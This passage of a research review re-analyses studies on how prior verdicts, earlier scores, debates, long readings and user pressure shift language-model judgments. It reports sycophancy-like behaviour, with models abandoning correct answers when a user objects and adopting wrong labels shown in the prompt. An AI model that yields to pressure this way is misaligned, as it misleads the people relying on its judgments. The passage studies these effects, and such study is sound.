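| Balanced | Change in P("no") | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| 90% "yes" | Change in P("yes") | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

All three histories moved answers toward "yes", and the one full of approvals moved them least. Compared with a balanced history, a run of approvals lowered an item's chance of a "yes" by about 5 points, and a run of rejections raised it by about 1. This contrast effect is weak, since most of the movement toward "yes" is common to all three histories. Part of that common movement may reflect where the answers started, because an item with ten "no" answers in a fresh context can only move toward "yes". The starting point can't explain the differences between the histories, because all three used the same items.

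The probabilities that Temkit read directly from GPT-4.1 Nano support this reading. On the code items, the model's probability of "yes" was 0.13 in a fresh context, and it rose after both negative and positive histories. Five examples in the appendix, comments such as "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?", also support it. The same model called each comment inappropriate ten times out of ten in a fresh context, but appropriate ten times out of ten after ten turns of mostly rejections. Temkit describes these as cases of a model resisting its history, but a model that only resisted would have kept calling the comments inappropriate.

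In a further analysis in the study, scores showed assimilation when the history's verdict matched the right answer for the item (mean score +0.051) and contrast when it didn't (−0.110). A single shift toward "yes" can produce both results. Temkit coded the ambiguous items as "yes", so "yes" counts as the right answer for about two thirds of the items. When those items gain "yes" answers, the score is positive after a positive history, which matches the right answer, and negative after a negative history, which doesn't. The clearly bad items, for which "no" is right, hardly moved.

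The contrast is much clearer for the ambiguous items alone. Temkit's regression coefficients give them an average score of −0.207 after negative histories, −0.161 after balanced ones and +0.039 after positive ones. By the formula, "yes" gained about 21, 16 and 4 points, respectively.

Reading the scores this way also changes how to interpret two of the study's other findings. Temkit reports that negative histories shift answers 1.52 times as much as positive ones, and attributes this to a pull toward negative verdicts. A general shift toward "yes" combined with contrast would have the same result, because the two add up after rejections and partly cancel after approvals. To find the source of the asymmetry, Temkit asked two small models "Should this code be rejected?" instead of the original question. The ratio fell from 1.41 to 1.12 in one and from 1.11 to 0.98 in the other, but with 21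 items none of these asymmetries was statistically significant. Temkit also calls Qwen3 4B contrarian because its scores were positive. By the formula, though, a positive score after a negative history means more "no" answers, so this may be the one model that clearly followed its history.

The mistake, if it is one, affects the direction of the effect but not its size. Flips are counted regardless of direction. The overall d probably understates the movement, because scores of opposite sign partly cancel even when all three histories push answers the same way. The three means in the table average −0.054, while the average movement toward "yes" is 0.089.

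Re-analyzing the posted data would show whether judgments move toward the earlier verdicts or away from them. The summary that chutapp posted with an earlier version of the data, covering 11 models, describes the result as "Assimilation, not contrast". Anyone can check this without using the score, because each record in that data gives the type and length of the history, the item and the parsed answer. The check is to count how often an item got a "yes" after each kind of history. The count should also cover the unclassified replies. The overall gap between negative and positive histories is only 6 points, and if those replies leaned toward "yes" after one kind of history and toward "no" after the other, they could account for most of it.

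Whether the shift counts as drift depends partly on its direction. As with the twenty rejected arguments, a history of mostly bad code could justify a small move toward "no", but it gives no reason to become more lenient. The earlier verdicts could still show the model how strict the standard is meant to be, so a model that was too harsh in a fresh context might have a good reason to become more lenient. However, Temkit's verdicts were accurate in every kind of history, so this would not explain why approvals and rejections had different effects.

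### Length, placement and content of the history

Histories of 5 turns moved answers about as much as histories of 50. The fitted slope is −0.00005 per turn, so 45 more turns change the score by about −0.002. This also holds for negative and positive histories separately. Temkit infers that the model picks up a pattern in the first few turns and then stops responding to further repetition. No history was shorter than five turns, so the shift may already have been present after one or two. In a check on the answer probabilities, GPT-4.1 Nano leveled off by five turns, but Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, did not level off as clearly.

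Temkit then tested whether the position of the negative turns matters. The same two models judged the code items after 50 turns, of which 5 were negative verdicts and 45 were balanced. The score was −0.36 with the negative turns at the start, −0.39 with them at the end, and −0.38 with them spread throughout. Temkit concludes that any five one-sided turns are enough, wherever they occur.

This test has no condition with 50 balanced turns and no added negative ones, but the main experiment does, for the same models and items. The scores after 50 balanced turns were −0.30 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.45 for Llama, or about −0.38 on average. The five negative turns therefore had no visible effect beyond that of the balanced turns. If they had no effect, this test can't show whether their position matters.

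In a more informative control, Temkit replaced the 50 balanced judgments with 50 unrelated factual questions and their answers, such as the capital of France. GPT-4.1 Nano's score shrank from −0.30 to −0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero, and Llama's shrank from −0.45 to −0.18. So most of the shift on these items depends on having judged other items before, and a long conversation about something else has much less effect. Seeing other items judged, whatever the verdicts, may change the standard the model applies. This is a simpler interpretation than Temkit's, which attributes the effect to the history's polarity even though the balanced history had none.

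### Why a sorted batch looks like drift

In another experiment, three small models each judged all 21 items of a domain in one conversation, with their own earlier verdicts as the history. The clearly good items came first, then the ambiguous ones, then the clearly bad ones. The share of "no" answers rose from 0.07 near the start to 1.0 at position 14 and stayed there. In the main text, Temkit describes this as a loop in which early approvals lead to more approvals and later rejections lead to more rejections.

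But the clearly bad items also begin at position 14 (counting from 0), so a model that judged every item in a fresh context would show much the same rise. Temkit acknowledges this in the appendix. The comparison with fresh contexts gives little sign of a loop, since the average score in the sorted batch, −0.015, was not distinguishable from zero.

When Temkit alternated good and bad items, the trend across positions disappeared, as expected, since the items no longer got steadily worse. But the average departure from fresh-context verdicts was −0.116, larger than in the sorted batch. Temkit recommends a fresh context for each important verdict and mixed batches where that costs too much, but this experiment supports only the use of fresh contexts. To test for a loop, an experimenter would have to place the same item early in some conversations and late in others, and compare each verdict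 with the one the item gets in a fresh context.

### Contrast between neighboring items

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, shuffled research proposals to separate the effect of order from that of quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judged the same 30 proposals in 200 batches. Each batch put all 30 in the prompt in a new random order, and the model accepted or rejected them one after another. Across the batches, each proposal therefore came after many different proposals.

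Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance. Part of this raw 6.4-point gap could appear even if earlier verdicts had no influence. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after the model accepts one, the remaining proposals are slightly worse on average. With 30 proposals, this can account for at most 3.4 points. Differences in strictness between batches tend to shrink the gap, because acceptances cluster in the lenient batches.

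To remove both influences, Li and Ding fitted a model to the verdicts:

log odds of acceptance = quality + β₁Y₁ + β₂Y₂ + β₃Y₃ + γF + batch

Y₁ is 1 if the model accepted the previous proposal and 0 if it rejected it. Y₂ and Y₃ are defined the same way for the two proposals before that. F is 1 only for the first proposal in the batch, and the last term measures how lenient the model was in that batch. A negative β means contrast, and a positive β means assimilation.

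β₁ was negative for all three judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the three values were −1.055, −0.380 and −0.311, which are large effects. Take a proposal that has a 60% chance of acceptance after three rejections. If the model has just accepted the previous proposal instead, the chance falls to about 34%, and after three acceptances in a row it falls to about 21%. Gemini's verdicts depended only on the one immediately before. As a check, Li and Ding used the fitted models to predict how verdicts would follow one another in 100 new batches, and 34 of the 36 observed rates fell within the predicted 95% ranges.

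These results rule out simple copying as the main process, because copying produces assimilation and these judges tended toward contrast. The data don't show whether the judges were reacting to their own last verdict or to the quality of the last proposal, since good proposals are accepted more often. Kang's method of writing a "yes" or "no" into the history as the model's reply would separate the two.

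The first proposal in a batch has no verdict before it, so judging it partly resembles judging in a fresh context, although the model already has all 30 proposals in its input. Gemini accepted proposals in first position less often than proposals that followed a rejection. This fits the re-reading of Temkit's scores in which earlier judgments make "yes" more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 instead accepted proposals in first position more often. The proposal with a 60% chance of acceptance after three rejections would have about a 91% chance in first position.

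Contrast of this kind appeared in older models too. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, had four models rate how relevant passages were to a search query, from 0 to 3. The passages came from a standard test collection in which people had already rated them. Each batch opened with passages that people had rated either 3 or 0 and continued with passages they had rated 2. The second part was identical in both versions, so any difference in its ratings came from the opening. Chen and colleagues ran 20 trials on each of ten queries. Averaging their results over the queries gives these mean ratings for the passages in the second part:

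| Model | 4 opening passages, 4 rated: after irrelevant → after highly relevant | 8 opening passages, 8 rated: after irrelevant → after highly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.86 → 1.37 | 1.86 → 1.30 |
| GPT-4o | 1.67 → 1.08 | 2.06 → 1.29 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2.07 → 1.68 | 2.10 → 1.97 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2.04 → 1.65 | 1.70 → 1.75 |

In seven of the eight comparisons, a passage got a lower rating after highly relevant passages than after irrelevant ones. The exception was the larger Llama model with the longer batches, where the difference was small and barely significant (p = 0.049). For GPT-4o the difference was 0.6 to 0.8 points on a three-point range. People who assess search results show the same effect, which an earlier study named threshold priming because the first documents are thought to set the standard for later ones.

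The effect also varied by query. With the short batches, GPT-4o showed contrast on nine of the ten queries, but on the one about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation it gave slightly higher ratings after the relevant passages. This spread matters more than the very small p-values, since many trials drew on the same few passages. Chen and colleagues also never had the model rate a passage alone, so it is unclear whether good openings lowered the ratings, bad ones raised them, or both.

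Not all judges show a contrast effect. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) reports that ratings of the same answer changed when the judging model also saw contributions from the answering model's peers, and that different judges' ratings shifted in opposite directions. A correction estimated on one judge could therefore make another judge's ratings worse.

### An earlier score for the same text

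In all of these experiments, the earlier verdicts were about other items. But a system may also send a rejected draft back for revision and then have it graded again with the old score still in the prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* with 20 texts of decent but not outstanding quality, five each of summaries, code reviews, creative pieces and factual answers. Eight models graded them from 0 to 5, with an acceptance threshold of 4.0.

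The text never changed, but the prompt came in three versions:

1. The text and the grading criteria, with nothing about earlier attempts.
2. The same, with a note that the text was a revision.
3. The same again, with an attempt number and a prior score.

The researchers drew the prior score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. They made 100 calls for each combination of model, text, version and randomness setting, with four randomness settings in total. Of the 192,000 evaluations attempted, 185,271 produced usable scores. The table gives the difference between the third version and the first.

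| Model | Change in score | Change in share accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | +4.2 |

For the first seven models, the 95% interval for the change in score lies below zero, though only narrowly for Gemma and the largest Llama. Scores from the two best-known commercial models changed the most. The small Llama 3.2 was also affected, but the two larger Llamas barely were. Code reviews were much less affected than the other kinds of text.

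Kapetanovic and colleagues call the effect anchoring, the psychologists' term for estimates that stay too close to a number people have just seen. The scores did move toward the prior score. But every prior score was a failing grade, so the experiment can't distinguish a pull toward the number from a tendency to grade previously failed work more harshly. If the number itself pulls the grade, a lower number should lower the grade more. GPT-4.1 showed little sign of this on one piece of creative writing. Its average grade fell from 5.00 without a prior score to 4.36 with one, but the probabilities it gave to the possible score digits were almost the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. The same model's grade for a summary about relativity did depend on the number, and the fitted slope implies a grade about 0.8 lower after a prior score of 1.0 than after one of 3.9. Testing prior scores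 higher than the grade the text gets in a fresh context would separate the two explanations, since only a pull toward the number would raise the grade.

A second experiment gives better evidence of assimilation because its verdicts were unordered categories. People had sorted messages from a commercial messaging system into three compliance classes. For 219 of these messages, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it to GPT-4.1 as the earlier verdict. The model had labeled 167 of the messages correctly without an earlier verdict, but it switched to the assigned wrong label on 17 of those (10.18%) when that label was in the prompt. Across all 219 messages, the number of answers that matched the assigned wrong label rose from 25 to 41.

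Showing GPT-4.1 the earlier verdict also made it correct fewer existing errors. An older classifier had mislabeled another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 labeled 48 of them correctly when it was not shown the old label, and 25 when it was.

Telling the model to ignore the metadata had mixed results. With the compliance labels, the warning eliminated the average loss of accuracy, although the interval extends about 5 points either way. Even with the warning, 7 of 163 correct answers changed to the assigned wrong label. For the summary about relativity, the grade fell by 0.46 with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason through each criterion before grading increased the drop to 0.63.

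Whether all of this counts as drift depends on what the model could have known. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the prior scores and wrong labels were random. A real earlier verdict usually carries some information, and a careful human grader might also give it some weight. The old classifier's labels deserved little weight because it was right only about half the time, but the model had no information about that either. The safest conclusion is that the second verdicts were not independent of the first, which matters to anyone who counts them as a separate check. An earlier verdict in the prompt can have this effect even if no user argues for it.

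A verdict on another item tends to push the judgment away from it, while a verdict on the same item pulls the judgment closer. The inclusion/exclusion model of Schwarz and Bless would predict this difference. An earlier score for a text easily becomes part of the judge's impression of that text, whereas a different proposal or passage can serve only as a standard of comparison, like the politicians in the scandal experiment. This explanation comes after the fact, and the studies also differ in their models, tasks and scales. A direct test would use two prompts that both include "Prior score: 2.0" and differ only in whether that score is for the current text or the previous one. If the explanation is right, the score should lower the new grade in the first case and raise it in the second.

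## Stated positions after long discussion and reading

The histories in the last two sections contained answers, verdicts and scores, but hardly any arguments about the question. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models that had discussed a question at length or read whole books.

The experiment has three stages. A model answers a question, carries out a task that adds a lot of text to its context, and then answers the same question again. There were four tasks:

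1. Debate: two models with opposing views discuss the question.
2. Persuasion: for ten rounds, one model tries to change the other's mind with one assigned technique, such as giving information or appealing to empathy.
3. Reading: the model reads and summarizes a political text of up to 80,000 words.
4. Research: the model searches the web for material about the same text and writes a report.

The debate and persuasion experiments used 30 safety queries and 30 moral dilemmas, with three runs of each. The safety queries were requests that one model answered and another refused. One of the dilemmas asks whether a city should let street artists perform with amplified sound when a backlog has delayed their permit. The reading and research experiments used 51 political questions and 14 texts, half conservative and half progressive, ranging from Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in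 France* to a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders.

Geng and colleagues measured a model's position in three ways. The model chose between two opposing statements, rated its agreement from 0 to 100, and chose an action in a scenario where each option implied a position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the chosen statement changed, then the percentage in which the action changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
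|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

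### What a 54.7% shift counts

After a debate, GPT-5 switched to the other statement in 54.7% of cases. Like the flip rate, this figure is the share of answers that changed, so it can't be compared directly with a mean change in probability.

The figures also appear to compare a single answer before the task with a single answer after it, so some answers will change by chance. If the model chooses a statement with probability p before the task and q after it, and the two answers are otherwise independent, then

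P(answer changes) = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

When the task has no effect, q = p and this becomes 2p(1 − p). A model that gives its usual answer 85% of the time would then change its answer in 25.5% of cases, slightly more often than Claude 4 Sonnet did after a debate. Chance alone can't raise the expected rate above 50%, so GPT-5's 72.7% must include a real effect of the task, but results around 25% could be due to chance alone.

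Geng and colleagues do not report the obvious control, which is to ask the question twice with nothing in between. Answers can vary considerably by chance. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots gave different scores to the same items on the same day with an identical prompt, and changing the order of the items appeared to increase the differences.

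In AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), the first author, Jiayi Geng, cites p-values below 0.05 as evidence that the shifts are not noise. However, the tests for individual models in the reading experiment check whether the share of changed answers is greater than zero. A share can't be negative, so any random variation will push it above zero.

The agreement ratings have a similar problem. Geng and colleagues count a shift as positive when it goes against the side the model started on. After a debate, the mean shift was 29.2 points for GPT-5, 19.1 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 18.0 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 13.4 for GPT-OSS-120B. But a model that answered 30 or 70 at random would repeat its rating half the time and move 40 points to the other side the rest of the time, so its mean shift would be +20 with no influence from the task.

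Which kind of persuasion works best also depends on whether the choice or the rating is measured. Compared with debate, information raised GPT-5's share of changed choices by 18 points but its mean rating shift by only 0.2. Appeals to values produced the largest rating shift, 35.6 points, but changed fewer choices (60.8%) than any other persuasion technique.

The research task serves as a rough control for the political questions. GPT-5 changed its choice in only 1.7% of cases after research, so its answers to these questions are probably stable when nothing influences them, and most of its changes after reading are unlikely to be chance. This doesn't apply to the dilemmas and safety queries, which the researchers selected differently.

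### Selected disagreements and assigned sides

Geng and colleagues had models generate 600 moral dilemmas and kept 60 on which the models took opposing positions, 30 for the commercial models and 30 for the open ones. The models also disagreed on the safety queries. Using such cases makes sense for a debate, but it means that 54.7% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5 would change its stated position on dilemmas in general.

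Selecting items on which two models disagree can also increase the number of changes that happen by chance. Suppose both models favor the same statement 80% of the time. Sometimes one of them picks the other statement by chance, and the two appear to disagree. Asked again, that model will return to its usual answer 80% of the time, even if the debate has no effect. This would affect the results if the answers used to select the items also served as the "before" answers.

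Role-play may also affect the models' answers. The debate prompt tells each model that it can argue for its own view and that the other agent will start with an opposing one. If a model treats this as a part to play, its answer after the debate may partly reflect how such a discussion is supposed to end.

A later study, *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), had pairs of models discuss 20 controversial topics for 20 turns and asked for their stance after every turn. When two copies of a model talked without assigned sides, their stance settled at a level that depended on the model. With assigned sides, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral whichever side they had, and GPT models assigned to oppose a topic sometimes ended up supporting it. When a model's stance shifts in a debate, part of the shift may therefore be movement away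 from a position that the model was assigned but never held.

Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, measured both kinds of movement in the same conversations. They ran 480 debates of 20 rounds each on whether human activity or natural processes are the primary cause of climate change. One model, the Discussant, had no assigned side. The other, the Opponent, had to argue for human causes, argue for natural causes or stay neutral. Both models rated their position on a scale from 0 (full support for natural causes) to 6 (full support for human causes).

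OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna hardly moved as the Discussant. It started at 5.91 on average and changed by −0.11 when its Opponent was another copy of Luna and by +0.03 when its Opponent was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. As the Opponent, Luna moved 1.23 and 1.16 points toward human causes. Gemini moved more than Luna as the Discussant, changing by −0.93 against Luna and by −0.63 against another copy of Gemini.

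The side that the Opponent argued made surprisingly little difference:

| Opponent's assigned position | Discussant before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Human causes | 5.28 → 5.02 | −0.26 |
| Neutral | 5.34 → 4.89 | −0.45 |
| Natural causes | 5.33 → 4.81 | −0.52 |

Discussants moved toward natural causes even when the Opponent argued for human ones. Their ratings shifted by about half a point after a debate with an Opponent that argued for natural causes, but only about half of that shift depended on which side the Opponent argued. The rest might come from discussing the topic at length, or from ratings near the top of the scale having more room to fall than to rise. Geng and colleagues' before-and-after comparison can't separate these components in their debates.

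No one appears to have directly replicated Geng and colleagues' 2025 study with models released in 2026. This experiment comes closest, but it can't show that newer models are steadier, because it used one topic with a well-established scientific answer, while the 2025 study used dilemmas written to have no obviously correct answer.

### Whether the arguments were good reasons

A changed answer counts as drift only if the arguments didn't justify it, which is hard to judge in debate and persuasion. One of the safety queries asks for a detailed guide to giving gifts to public officials under an imaginary law that permits them, which may be a disguised request for help with bribery. If the other model points this out and GPT-5 then refuses, its new answer accounts for something the first one missed. Geng and colleagues suggest that something like this happened, since Claude's frequent refusals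 made it more likely to persuade the other model that a query might be harmful.

The dilemmas have no agreed answers, so nobody can say how much the model's answers should change. A researcher could still test whether the quality of the arguments matters by replacing them with irrelevant or plainly bad ones of the same length. If the model changed its answers just as often, the reasons in the original arguments would explain little of the change.

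### Reading, and how much of it

The 27.2% for Grok 4 is an average over all 14 texts, although the study's abstract describes it as the result of reading texts from the opposing side. Grok changed 34% of its choices after the conservative texts and 20% after the progressive ones. On average, its agreement ratings moved 37 points away from its initial side after the conservative texts and did not move after the progressive ones. The progressive texts may have changed some answers while making others more extreme, so the movements canceled out.

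For GPT-5, the results for individual texts average 10.4%, while the main table gives 13.5%. After the conservative texts, about 15% of its choices changed, but the net movement toward conservative answers was only 7 points, so some answers moved the other way. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to about 22% of the questions, which left much more room to move in a conservative direction than in a progressive one.

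Grok's large shifts may also be a kind of role-play. The reading prompt calls for a summary that captures the spirit of the document, and after writing one, the model may answer in the same voice. Asking the model separately for the author's answer and its own would show whether the two differ.

To test which parts of a text matter, Geng and colleagues picked out the sentences in six of the texts that were closest in meaning to each of ten political topics. They then gave the model either the text without these sentences or the sentences alone. Grok changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and also in 90% when the 200 most relevant sentences were removed. Geng and colleagues conclude that a text's general framing matters more than what it says about a topic. But Grok also changed its answer in 90% of cases when it read only the 50 most relevant sentences,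 so either the relevant sentences or the rest of the text can be enough to produce the full effect. Each figure probably rests on about 30 cases, from three texts and ten topics.

Geng and colleagues gave four models about 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 tokens of two conservative and two progressive works. The share of changed answers generally rose with length for the conservative works, while for the progressive works, either most of the change appeared early or there was none. The researchers had chosen these four works because they produced visible changes, so the results describe texts already known to have an effect.

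In conversations of 2 to 10 rounds with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, the models' stated positions also changed early, while changes in their actions kept growing. In Temkit's experiment, by contrast, 50 earlier verdicts moved answers no more than 5 did. This may be because each additional argument can add something new, while another verdict on an unrelated item mostly repeats the pattern.

A longer history contains both more text and more arguments, so a length curve can't show which one changes the model's judgment. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) includes a control for length, though it measures task performance rather than judgment. Models scored 0.778 when they received a request in a single message and 0.734 when a long conversation only confirmed the original request. When the user kept revising the request over the same number of turns, the score fell to 0.469, so most of the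 loss came from the revisions rather than the length. The equivalent control for reading would be a book of the same length that has nothing to do with politics.

### Choices of action

Geng and colleagues describe changes in action as broadly in line with changes in stated positions, but the totals often differ. After debate, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its action in 40.0% of cases and its stated position in 24.9%, while GPT-5 changed its stated position more often than its action. The researchers don't report how often both changed together, so even equal totals could come from largely different questions.

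The action measure also seems to contain a lot of chance variation. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its actions in 30% of cases after reading conservative texts, 26% after reading progressive ones and about 24% after research on either kind. A rate that hardly depends on the material suggests that many of these actions would have changed anyway. Grok shows a much clearer effect of reading, with 48% of actions changed after conservative texts and 17% after progressive ones. (These average 32.5%, well above the 23.3% in the main table.)

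Some of the actions are weak evidence of a political position. In one scenario, the model works at a border checkpoint and has to approve or deny an application with missing documents. GPT-5-mini, which classified the actions, counted a denial as support for stricter immigration controls. But someone who favors looser immigration laws could also deny the application, because the current rules require it. For the moral dilemmas, GPT-5-mini had to assign long answers with many conditions to one side or the other, which is another source of error.

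So a change in a model's stated support does not reliably predict how often it will act differently. A similar gap appeared within the conversation itself in the climate change debates. When two copies of GPT-6 Luna talked, the Discussant accepted 98% of the Opponent's messages, but its own rating moved only about a tenth of a point.

### An attempt to separate revision from drift

In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) tried to distinguish belief changes that were based on evidence from those that were not. Their benchmark contains 2,400 series of conversations with simulated users about health, politics, personal values and products. Each series has 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user encounters new evidence, and in others there is only conversational pressure. Human annotators scored the user's beliefs after each session from −1 to +1 on several dimensions.

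The models read the conversations and estimated what the user believed, which is a different task from the one Geng and colleagues set. The scores therefore measure how well a model tracks the user's opinions, not how stable its own are. Because the conversations were written beforehand, the test also can't show whether a model would push a user toward a new opinion.

The most useful of the four measures is the Evidence Sensitivity Index (ESI):

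ESI = share of evidence sessions with an update − share of no-evidence sessions with an update

An update is a change of more than 0.15 in the model's estimate. A model that updates in 70% of the sessions with evidence and 28% of those without has an ESI of 0.42. The index doesn't measure whether the updates go in the right direction. When the two models, both from 2024, could also retrieve five earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42.

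The Drift Coherence Score (DCS), which is meant to measure resistance to drift, has a more serious flaw. It is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the user's actual belief, in sessions without new evidence. If the user's belief stays the same, the score is 1 no matter how much the model's estimate changes. If the belief changes slightly and the model's estimate follows it exactly, the score is close to 0. The published scores range from 0.57 to 0.81, so either the annotated beliefs changed in many of these sessions or the researchers calculated the score differently.

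Among six of the seven models Myakala and colleagues tested with retrieval, those that were better at following justified changes were generally also better at resisting drift. The seventh, GPT-4o, had the best score for following changes (0.83) and a low DCS (0.61). These results don't show the consistent trade-off between the two abilities that the paper reports. Evidence sensitivity also wasn't weakest on politics for all three models the paper breaks down by topic, since Claude's score on politics was 0.68, its second highest.

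The basic comparison behind the ESI would still be useful for a model's own judgments. A researcher could measure how often the model changes its answer after relevant evidence and subtract how often it changes its answer after an equally long conversation without such evidence.

### When the question is asked

The result can also depend on how often the researcher asks for a judgment. *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado) distinguishes step-by-step judgment, where people answer after each piece of evidence, from end-of-sequence judgment, where they answer once at the end. People may combine the evidence differently under the two procedures, which could explain why earlier research on legal judgments found conflicting order effects.

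Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, found that query timing affected the weight of early and late evidence differently in many language models than in people. They also found that the biases were stronger in newer models than in their predecessors.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a simple version of the comparison. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases, each with one part suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence. The order of the parts varied, and the models rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10 either once at the end or both midway and at the end. Each model completed 720 trials. The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the evidence of guilt came last, next to results from an earlier experiment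 with people.

| | Asked only at the end | Also asked midway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |

People, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 all gave more weight to the later evidence, and the extra question midway increased this effect, though in different ways. People gave even more weight to whichever evidence came last. In GPT-4o, the question raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.7 points when the evidence of innocence came last and by 1.3 when the evidence of guilt did. GPT-5.2 showed a smaller order effect than GPT-4o, contrary to the trend that Cekinmez and colleagues report, so the trend may depend on the task or the choice of models.

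Earlier evidence can also have more influence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same item of evidence first, fourth, seventh or tenth among neutral material. Several models, including Qwen3 with and without step-by-step reasoning, changed their stated belief more when the evidence came first.

Asking a model for its position after every round of a debate can therefore change its final position if the answers stay in the conversation. Siahkamari and colleagues collected their ratings in separate calls. A researcher can do the same by copying the conversation at each point and asking the question only in the copy, so that the original continues without the question or the answer.

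## A claim asserted by someone in the conversation

A model can change its answer during a debate because of the arguments, or only because someone in the conversation disagrees with it. To isolate the effect of disagreement, researchers give the model a claim without reasons and vary who makes it, how often and how firmly.

### From "this statement" to "this speaker"

The smallest such change attributes the claim to a person. *From Fact to Judgment* (Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür, 2025) tests this with 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions that provides a true and a false answer to each question. In one version, the model read a statement that a particular answer to a question is correct, and had to say whether the statement was correct. In the other, called the Conversational Judgment Task, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the same answer,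 and the model had to say whether Speaker 2 was correct. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Model | True answers: statement → speaker | False answers: statement → speaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 60.2 → 75.1 | 80.3 → 67.3 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6 → 75.4 | 90.4 → 78.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6 → 84.4 | 75.9 → 64.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0 → 37.0 | 79.7 → 77.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3 → 25.7 | 83.5 → 85.5 |

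The first three models became 11 to 19 percentage points more likely to say "yes", whether the speaker was right or wrong. Llama 3.1 8B became slightly less likely to say "yes", and the smaller Llama hardly changed. Averaged over true and false answers, no model's accuracy changed by more than 4 points, so the models told true from false about as well as before.

"Bias toward agreement" is a safer name for this than "sycophancy", the term Rabbani and colleagues use, because the user only asks about the exchange and is not Speaker 2. Part of the effect may also come from the wording. The statement calls the answer "the correct answer", while the speaker merely gives it, so a model could reject a true but incomplete answer in the statement and accept it from the speaker. This could explain the extra "yes" answers to true content, but it less naturally explains those to false content.

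Whenever a model had judged correctly, the researchers told it that the previous answer was incorrect and asked it to reevaluate. Their accuracy figures before and after give the share of correct judgments that each model then abandoned:

| Model | Correct "yes" abandoned: statement / speaker | Correct "no" abandoned: statement / speaker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 90% / 66% | 73% / 63% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 95% / 84% | 27% / 27% |
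| Gemma 3 12B | 71% / 34% | 30% / 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% / 100% | 79% / 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% / 98% | 86% / 39% |

In seven of the ten comparisons, the model kept its judgment more often when it was judging a speaker. Every model was also more likely to change a "yes" than a "no". One possible reason is that "the previous answer" could mean either the model's judgment or the answer contained in the prompt. If the model takes the objection to be about the answer in the prompt, the objection supports "no" but not "yes".

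The researchers did not challenge incorrect judgments, so the experiment can't show whether an objection corrects errors as often as it creates them. It also didn't include a neutral request to reconsider, so some of the switching could come from being asked again, regardless of the user's opinion.

### Pressing a wrong answer, then trying to undo it

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether a model returns to its original judgment once a user stops pressing a false claim. The experiment used seven models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 500 questions each from TruthfulQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge. That makes 14 pairs of a model and a benchmark. Each question went through the same steps:

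1. The model gets the question in a fresh context, which Shnaidman calls the clean context.
2. In a separate conversation, the user says that the answer might be a certain wrong option, then is "pretty sure" of it, then calls it "definitely" correct. The user repeats the question each time, and the model's replies stay in the history.
3. Shnaidman applies one of several recovery methods and asks the question again.

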